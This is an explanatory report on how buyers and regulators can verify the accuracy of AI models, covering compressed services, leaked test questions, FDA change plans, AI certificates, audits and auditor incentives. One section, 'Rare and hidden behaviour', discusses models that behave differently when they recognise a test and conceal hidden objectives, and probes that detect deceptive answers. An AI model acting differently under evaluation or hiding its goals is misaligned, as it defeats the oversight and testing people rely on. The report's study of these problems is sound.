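Compression seems to explain much of the gap. Six of the services ran compressed versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely and are cheaper to run. On average, these scored 9.0 points below the full-precision reference on AIME, a mathematics competition. Individual AIME scores are imprecise because it has only 30 questions, but the compressed versions also scored 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test with 500 questions. Quick tests of general knowledge showed no difference, so an assessor who rechecked a service with easy questions could miss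 the change.

The gap can be far larger if a seller misdescribes its product. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers of well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical test through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of three resellers. Of 24 reseller offerings, 11 failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers, which suggests, but does not prove, that some resellers had substituted another model. A careful hospital would avoid such sellers, but official suppliers can also make unannounced changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that a leading model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, and asks how a system can remain certified if the model inside it may change without notice.

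An assessor could watch for such changes by "fingerprinting" the service. Gao and colleagues send each service 1,024 fixed prompts and compare the probabilities it gives to possible next words with those from a reference service. Full-precision services averaged 99.7 out of 100 for similarity, and compressed ones averaged 92.1. The method needs no reference answers, so an assessor could use it every week. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to repeat the accuracy test, but it doesn't always mean worse answers. *DiFR* (2025), which compared five public services running the model Llama 3.1 8B, notes that differences can come from harmless choices, such as how a service formats a conversation.

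Buyers can reduce the problem by keeping the same dated version of a model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that customers kept using older models after newer ones appeared, perhaps because the older ones had already passed the customers' own tests. However, a frozen model will not reflect new dose limits, and its supplier may eventually withdraw it.

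*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a routine for buyers who have to update. They decide in advance which failures are unacceptable, group test questions by risk, ask each question several times, and check each group's results against its own threshold before adopting the new version. Grouping matters because the average error rate can improve while the dangerous cases get worse. If a new version of the hospital's model cut errors on easy requests from 0.2% to 0.1% but raised them on hard requests from 8.2% to 9.0%, the overall rate on the 90/10 mix would still fall, from 1.00% to 0.99%.

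Common Criteria's assurance continuity and FedRAMP's change rules also cover updates, but they address security and do not require anyone to remeasure the error rate.

### Leaked questions and lucky scores

A model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers. If it has memorised 40% of them and gets 5% of the other questions wrong, its measured error rate is 3%, but it will get 5% of customers' new questions wrong.

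Developers can gain a similar advantage by training on questions that resemble the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so a buyer who saw only the ArenaHard score would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

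Singh and colleagues also found that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, though this does not affect the arithmetic.

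Arena votes measure preference rather than accuracy, but picking the best-scoring of several versions would distort an accuracy test in the same way. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on 1,000 questions. On average, the luckiest version makes about 5.5 mistakes, an apparent error rate of 0.55%. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result and limit how many private versions a company can test. An assessor could also retest the chosen version on new questions, which would remove the advantage of a lucky first score.

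Fresh, private questions are the best defence against leaks, but they take a long time to produce. If an expert needs half an hour to write and check each one, the 3,000 or so questions needed to support a claimed error rate of 0.1% would take 1,500 hours, about 30 times as long as marking the answers. The questions may also stay private only until their first use. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that run their own models for Arena can collect every prompt sent to those models. An assessor who sends questions to a developer's servers reveals them in the same way, and so would have to replace the questions after each test or run the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor.

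Secrecy also makes the assessor's mistakes harder to find. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluations in which an organisation hides some or all of its method. Outside experts could correct Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would allow similar checks, but too late for certificates already issued.

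### Rare and hidden behaviour

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this undermines some of the evidence governments rely on. They say that recent AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Assessors mostly look for that evidence in the model's answers. But a model that conceals an objective throughout a test gives the same answers as a model without one, so assessors cannot use the answers to tell them apart.

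One objection is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and structured safety arguments, without proof that nothing can go wrong. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand the possible failures better, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen. They want assessors to also examine the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent assessors seldom have the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are immature. They also checked only four of the 21 documents in their survey against the original legal text, so their account of what the laws require is less reliable than their point about concealment.

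That point matters little for an ordinary error rate. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a particular ability, or to put limits on its bias. An average error rate for a defined use is a similar kind of claim, because it concerns only the model's answers, not its reasons for them. The rate would still be misleading if the model answered test questions more carefully than customers' questions.

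A test can miss rare behaviour even when the model conceals nothing. If a model gives a disastrous answer to 1 request in 100,000, a test of 3,000 requests has about a 3% chance of including one. Those answers add 0.001 percentage points to the average error rate, so a certificate for "under 0.1%" could be accurate and still offer no protection against them.

### The FDA's advance plan for changes

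The company that makes a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission before changing it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that improves an AI device through frequent retraining would therefore have to apply repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission for a set of future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

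Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, set out a method for making and testing them, and assess their effects. The December 2024 edition (FDA, 2024) explains what each part should contain.

The description should list a few specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining the model on new data from the same kind of patient. It should also state how often the company expects to make them and whether every hospital will get the same update. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a dosing calculator into a diagnostic tool.

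For each change, the company sets out which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, how it will test the result, and how it will tell users. It has to keep the test data separate from the training data and fix the passing score in advance. It must then compare the new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a gradual decline. If each update were allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, a device that started with a 1% error rate could reach 2% after five updates without failing a comparison with the previous version.

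If the new version misses the passing score, the company may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Otherwise it must record the failure and may not release the change. The assessment of effects covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

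The plan works well for a narrow device because the company and the FDA can agree on what will change and how to measure the effect. It would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, since a new version may alter the answers to almost any request. Each update would also have to be tested on new questions. A developer that updated a model monthly and claimed an error rate below 0.1% for one use would need about 36,000 new questions a year for that use alone.

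Many device makers do not control the model inside their product. Covington notes that the FDA expects them to evaluate the finished device, not only the model. The agency is also asking how device makers could detect changes by the model's developer, for example through contracts or technical controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says model developers might be able to file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to refer to in their applications. A change plan also does not address changes in how a device is used. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require a new check after release when the design changes, although performance can drift without a design change.

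### Sampling answers in service

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that clinicians could regularly review a sample of a device's answers after it goes on sale. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at first in return for stronger monitoring later. Lenz says the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

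A random sample of real answers reflects the current product and the current mix of requests. The questions cannot have leaked, because customers have only just asked them. If reviewers choose the sample after the model has answered, the model also cannot detect which answers will be checked. Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling because users report only the mistakes they notice.

Suppose the hospital reviews 300 random answers a month, which takes about five hours, and raises an alarm if it finds eight or more mistakes. While the true error rate is 1.0%, a false alarm will occur in about 1% of months. If the mix of requests shifts to 50/50 and the error rate rises to 4.2%, the hospital will have about a 94% chance of noticing within the first full month. It could then restrict the model to easy requests while it investigates, though some patients would already have received wrong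 answers.

A sample of 300 answers is too small to check a claimed error rate of 0.1%, but ten hospitals using the same version of the model in similar ways could collect enough in a month by pooling their reviews. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares such monitoring to the routine quality control of medical imaging equipment, but warns that organisations often keep their data in separate systems and that sharing it raises both privacy and technical problems.

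## What do today's AI certificates and audits check?

In December 2026, a hospital seeking outside confirmation of its model's accuracy could choose from several certificates and testing services, and governments were adding their own checks. None of the eight schemes in the table publishes a minimum share of answers that a model must get right. Most examine how a company manages its AI or whether a model could do serious harm.

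| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | Threshold for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Policies, records and interviews | None; the organisation sets its own criteria |
| URAC accreditation | How a health-care organisation develops or uses AI | Policies and a review of practice | None announced |
| AIUC-1, now offered with SOC 2 | One AI agent and the vendor's controls | Hostile tests, hallucination tests and documents | None published |
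| BSI's assessment for language models | A model that a company has adapted | Tests of outputs | "Measurable criteria", but no published minimum |
| AILuminate programme | A model's risks | Private benchmarks | The existing benchmark limits harmful answers, not false ones |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | Technical documents and test reports | The developer declares a figure; no legal minimum |
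| Illinois audits | A frontier developer's safety practices | Yearly outside audit | None; the law concerns catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and model safety | Outside auditor and board review | None |

### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. The auditor reads records and interviews staff to check whether the organisation follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

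The standard requires an organisation to define how it will test its AI systems and by what criteria, but the organisation chooses those criteria. Suppose one tax helpline lets its chatbot get 10% of answers wrong, and another allows only 1%. If the first chatbot gets 9% wrong and the second gets 2% wrong, the first helpline has met its limit, while the second has to take corrective action even though its chatbot makes far fewer errors.

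MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model performs acceptably. The audit firm Sensiba similarly says that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Both organisations offer products to fill this gap. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), who have no such product, likewise describe ISO/IEC 42001 in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* as a management-system standard, not a technical specification for individual systems.

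URAC, an American non-profit that accredits health-care companies, has separate AI programmes for developers and users. URAC calls the result accreditation, but it is closer to what ISO calls certification. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), an account of going through the process, presents it as a way of ensuring trustworthy AI governance in health-care workflows and decisions. "Ensuring" is a strong word for a review of governance. Such a review may help a hospital catch wrong doses, but a pharmacist would not learn from it how often the dosing tool is wrong.

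### The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025. Agents are systems that use tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a company's files or sending e-mails. Most agents contain a general-purpose model, so AIUC-1 is more relevant to the correctness of model outputs than a certificate for an organisation is.

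Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a standard with more than 50 controls in six areas, including reliability. The vendor chooses which agent to certify. AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm, such as the British certification body BSI, examines the vendor's documents and controls. Sensiba explains that the audit firm sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC also approves the audit firms and sells insurance for certified agents, so buyers have reason to ask how independent the process is.

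AIUC-1 requires vendors to appoint outside experts to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The expected evidence is a report on the risks tested, the method and the findings, with a timetable for fixing problems. The requirement sets no maximum hallucination rate. As written, an agent that invents something in 10% of its answers could meet it, provided that the vendor tests, reports and works on the faults. AIUC may be stricter when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but a buyer would have to ask for the test report to find out.

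Buyers can infer little about accuracy from a certificate that the accounting firm KPMG received. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent aIQ Capture had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including some for hallucinations, harmful content and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of an agent). According to CFO Dive, KPMG said the tests had revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. They may still have revealed minor ones, and a false answer may not count as a vulnerability.

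KPMG's announcement gives no error rate. If all 900 tests had been about hallucinations and the agent had passed every one, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on such tests was below about 0.33%. If only 100 had been about hallucinations, a perfect record would put the limit at about 3%. The testers designed the requests to be challenging, so KPMG's staff might see fewer mistakes in ordinary use.

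In October 2026 AIUC formed a partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2 audits. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says the new assessment combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. SOC 2 covers the vendor's general controls and adds no limit on wrong answers, so the combination offers a buyer who cares about accuracy little more than AIUC-1 alone.

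Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. The quarterly results matter because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so an agent could do badly in last month's hallucination test and still have a valid certificate.

### Services that test outputs

BSI sells a test of the outputs themselves, the *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*. It is an independent technical evaluation of a language model that a company has adapted, using "defined, measurable criteria" and realistic uses. BSI says this can help a company demonstrate that its system is fit for purpose. But BSI does not publish the criteria, a minimum score or the number of questions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a successful result means 80% accuracy or 99.9%.

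The customer may know much more. If BSI agrees on suitable questions with a hospital and reports the error rate with a margin of uncertainty, the hospital could have the evidence it needs. A patient or another hospital would need to see the report to have the same evidence.

BSI also offers a broader performance service for AI systems. According to its brochure *AI Performance* (2025), the service produces a "Confirmation Letter" stating that BSI has tested a system against quantifiable metrics for performance, robustness and fairness. This resembles what ISO calls verification, which confirms results already obtained. The brochure also claims that audits of algorithms increase the accuracy of outputs by 18% to 32%, but this is best treated as advertising because the brochure doesn't describe the algorithms or the audits.

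BSI says on its page about language models that three accreditation bodies have accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Those accreditations cover its audits of management systems, not its tests of a language model's answers.

AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes one such test in Singapore, of a multinational insurer's public chatbot that gave advice on road safety. The tester used one language model to write questions from the chatbot's knowledge base and another to judge whether each answer matched the meaning of the relevant passage. It checked citations and measured how often the chatbot refused to answer, and people investigated some results by hand. The tester also asked questions based on outside documents and general knowledge, to find out whether the chatbot stayed consistent and whether it answered when it should not have.

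This tested correctness for one product. However, the main accuracy test took its reference answers from the chatbot's knowledge base, so a chatbot would pass even if it repeated an outdated speed limit from there. Questions written by a model may also differ from the ones drivers ask.

### The AILuminate programme

MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program in February 2026, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers would practice on one set of tests and take official tests on private questions. MLCommons also planned a simple risk label for buyers, and versions of the tests for different languages, regions and industries.

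The announcement opens with the problem of verifying that AI systems are reliable, but MLCommons describes the planned label as an indicator of "model safety". Reliability and safety can be quite different. For example, MLCommons's existing safety benchmark, AILuminate, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules for the hazard being tested. A model earns the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break these rules, which means fewer than 12 violations on the official set of about 12,000 prompts.

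This is a numerical threshold tested on a large sample, which the other voluntary schemes lack. But a wrong tax deadline is not one of these hazards, so a model could give one every time and keep the top grade. The benchmark's category for specialist advice, on subjects such as health and law, covers risky advice given without suitable warnings, but a wrong dose is still wrong if the response also says to consult a doctor.

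MLCommons could test accuracy the same way, with private questions and published grades. It would first need reference answers for each subject, which are harder to write than rules about what a model should never say.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, a process called conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, developers do this assessment themselves. They check their quality-management system and technical documents, confirm that they designed the AI system as the documents describe, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

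In ISO's terms this is a first-party declaration, not a certification. An outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products whose safety laws already require one. An employer who buys a hiring tool therefore receives the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires the developer to declare, but usually no independent confirmation of it. Market authorities can investigate later, and a developer who declares a false figure risks a penalty, so the declaration is more credible than an advertisement.

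These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover.

One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards organisations have not finished the technical standards, which Autischer and colleagues reported were still incomplete in January 2026. If a developer follows an officially recognised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Autischer and colleagues explain that without such standards, developers lack clear guidance and certification bodies lack objective criteria.

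They also assessed a system without using those standards. Their system recognised facial expressions for an art installation in which the viewer's emotions change the course of a film. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and concentrated on two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness. The first version failed because its data contained too little information about age, race and other characteristics to show whether the system worked equally well for different people. Technical tests then revealed more problems, including inconsistent performance. The researchers improved the model and its documentation until it met the criteria they had examined.

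The researchers built the improved system and also judged it, so their positive verdict is not independent evidence that it works well. The faults they found along the way are more informative, because they suggest that an assessor who reads only documents can miss problems that a test of the system would expose. The researchers consider the catalogue useful preparation for the AI Act, but not a substitute for the missing standards.

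### American audits of the most capable models

American lawmakers have mostly focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new measures in three states. The article comes from Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills.

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, a law that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditors' access and the publication of results. Developers must also publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor could fault a company that neglected its own precautions against a dangerous cyberattack. A model that gave millions of people the wrong tax deadline would cause a lot of trouble but would not pose that kind of risk.

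California and Virginia are working on rules for AI audits. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for independent auditors, and AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer an AI audit without joining a state register. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. California's working groups could in principle write standards for measuring accuracy, but the registration requirement does not create such standards.

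In September 2026, the White House signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors' work itself has no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet all of these deadlines before its auditor had finished examining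 anything.

The White House's description of the controls also has little to do with accuracy. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A chatbot could meet that standard and still invent a drug dose. There may be good reasons to deal with the more dangerous behaviour first, but an auditor's approval under the accord would be weak evidence that a model's answers are true.

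### Levels of confidence in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how deeply an auditor looked. None of the American measures described above provides this information.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings.

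An AAL, like an evaluation assurance level in Common Criteria, describes how much confidence the examination justifies, not how good the model is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with high confidence that a model often gives bad medical advice, while an AAL-1 audit could find nothing wrong with the same model because the company supplied flattering results.

Brundage and colleagues do include accuracy in their proposal. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Unintended behaviour includes harm from a system with an "unreliable performance profile", and they give false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent. If a developer claimed a low error rate on medical questions as part of its safety case, an auditor could check the claim. But the proposal sets no acceptable error rate, and the auditor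 would have to divide its time among many other questions, such as whether someone could steal the model.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change, an approach that would suit an accuracy certificate well.

Auditors may struggle to produce such findings at any level. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, supports outside assessment in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, but warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

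### Accuracy claims without a certificate

Companies can advertise an error rate without a certificate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000.

At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product when the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated. In September 2024 he announced a settlement and said the advertised figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. The settlement included no fine and did not establish the true rate.

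The figure would have been very hard to support by testing. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination. At one minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, and comparing a summary with a patient's full record would usually take more than a minute. The result can also change greatly depending on which mistakes count as severe, so a hospital could not interpret the figure without knowing the definition.

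The five-year settlement requires Pieces to explain what any advertised measure of its AI's output means and how it calculated the figure. Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor to substantiate its product's performance, and must then keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Either option would give hospitals more information than the original percentage, but the settlement does not require any particular level of accuracy.

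A later federal case involved a company whose accuracy figure depended on what its product was used for. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged in April 2025 that the company had developed the underlying model for academic writing, and that it was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. Guessing would be 50% accurate on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

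The FTC finalized its order that August. Workado may not advertise how effective such products are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The rule applies to whatever figure the company advertises, so Workado could lawfully sell a detector that is 53% accurate if it described the detector honestly.

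## What keeps an assessor honest?

A developer that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor, and can hire a different one next year. An assessor that reports problems may lose the client, and one known for leniency may attract more clients. Accreditation bodies check assessors for impartiality, but the company being assessed still pays them. FedRAMP invited its assessors to give private warnings because of this conflict of interest.

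An assessor can be lenient without lying. Suppose a certificate requires an error rate below 0.8%, and the assessor finds 30 wrong answers among 3,000, a rate of 1%. If the assessor then drops ten of those 30 questions as ambiguous, the rate falls to 0.67% and the model passes. Some of the ten may really have been ambiguous, so an outsider would struggle to prove bias.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

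The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, rechecked their qualifications every two years and could decertify them for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

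Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
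- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these factories. Auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Among the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

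Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the experiment.

The evidence that the new rules made reports more honest is stronger than the evidence that they made factories cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the comparison factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty comparison factories, and it falls by almost half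 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat visits. Reported pollution jumped when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomize that step.

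An AI scheme could copy all four changes, and repeating the assessor's work would be easier than in Gujarat. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but an assessor can store a model's answers so that a second grader can judge the same text. Rechecking 20% of 3,000 answers at a minute each would take ten hours. The second grader should also write some new questions, because regrading would not reveal that the assessor had picked easy ones. A regulator could also check whether certified models' error rates cluster just below the threshold, which would be a reason to suspect the assessors.

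The drawback is cost. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and that excludes the cost of the engineers' visits. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because auditors often didn't carry out the audit properly at the old price.

### Who applies for a certificate

A voluntary certificate can mislead buyers even if no assessor takes a bribe, because the companies that apply for it may be worse than average. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among websites. He studied TRUSTe, which sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year, and a competing seal, BBBOnLine. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose programs visited websites, signed up for e-mail and installed downloads to see whether spam or spyware followed.

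| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a website only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

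A dubious website probably has more to gain from a seal of approval than a famous shop that customers already trust, so if the check is easy to pass, dubious sites will apply in large numbers. TRUSTe, which issued such seals, relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and earned a fee for granting a seal but none for refusing one. From January 2003 onwards, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

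TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. It also said its standards covered privacy and informed choice, which SiteAdvisor's tests for spam and spyware did not measure. This objection about scope is fair. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that a site could send hundreds of e-mails a week and keep its seal, but he argued that visitors took the seal as a sign that a site behaved well generally.

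BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members look better than average, although only three of the 287 sites were bad, which is too few to be sure. Its checks were also slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

The same selection could happen with AI. A developer known for accurate models might not bother with a certificate, while one whose model often invents facts could benefit greatly from a certificate that is easy to get. A test that inaccurate models cannot pass would remove most of the problem. Publishing failed attempts would also help, because buyers could see which developers had tried several assessors before one approved their model.

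### The PIP breast implants

Easy standards were not the main problem in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker. European law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system and the design of its implants, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier (a separate company from TÜV Informationstechnik, which tested the Infineon chip).

PIP's approved implant design called for silicone gel from the supplier NuSil, but from late 2002 PIP secretly used an unapproved gel of its own. French inspectors discovered this only in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès pour le certificateur TÜV* reports that PIP sold nearly a million defective implants, and that TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and 2010 without finding a violation. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the gel before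 they arrived.

PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the NuSil records alone, according to Cour de cassation (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court. Those records showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. TÜV's auditors reviewed PIP's purchasing department in November 2004.

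Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 and argued that a look at the invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) says that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. The court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to each country to decide when a patient can claim compensation.

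National courts then disagreed. Germany's federal court dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, according to the case history in Bundesgerichtshof (2016). In another patient's case, Bundesgerichtshof (2020) ruled that patients could not base a claim on the contract between TÜV and PIP. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), German courts rejected claims in more than 240 decisions, and Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also ruled in TÜV Rheinland's favour.

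French courts held TÜV responsible. An appeal court found that the records should have prompted an unannounced visit, which would have revealed the hidden gel. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. The court rejected the claims of another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Paris appeal court set provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 (Cour d'appel, 2021).

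In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties. But it sent the question of compensation to another court, because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. In 2024 French judges again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections it should have made (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

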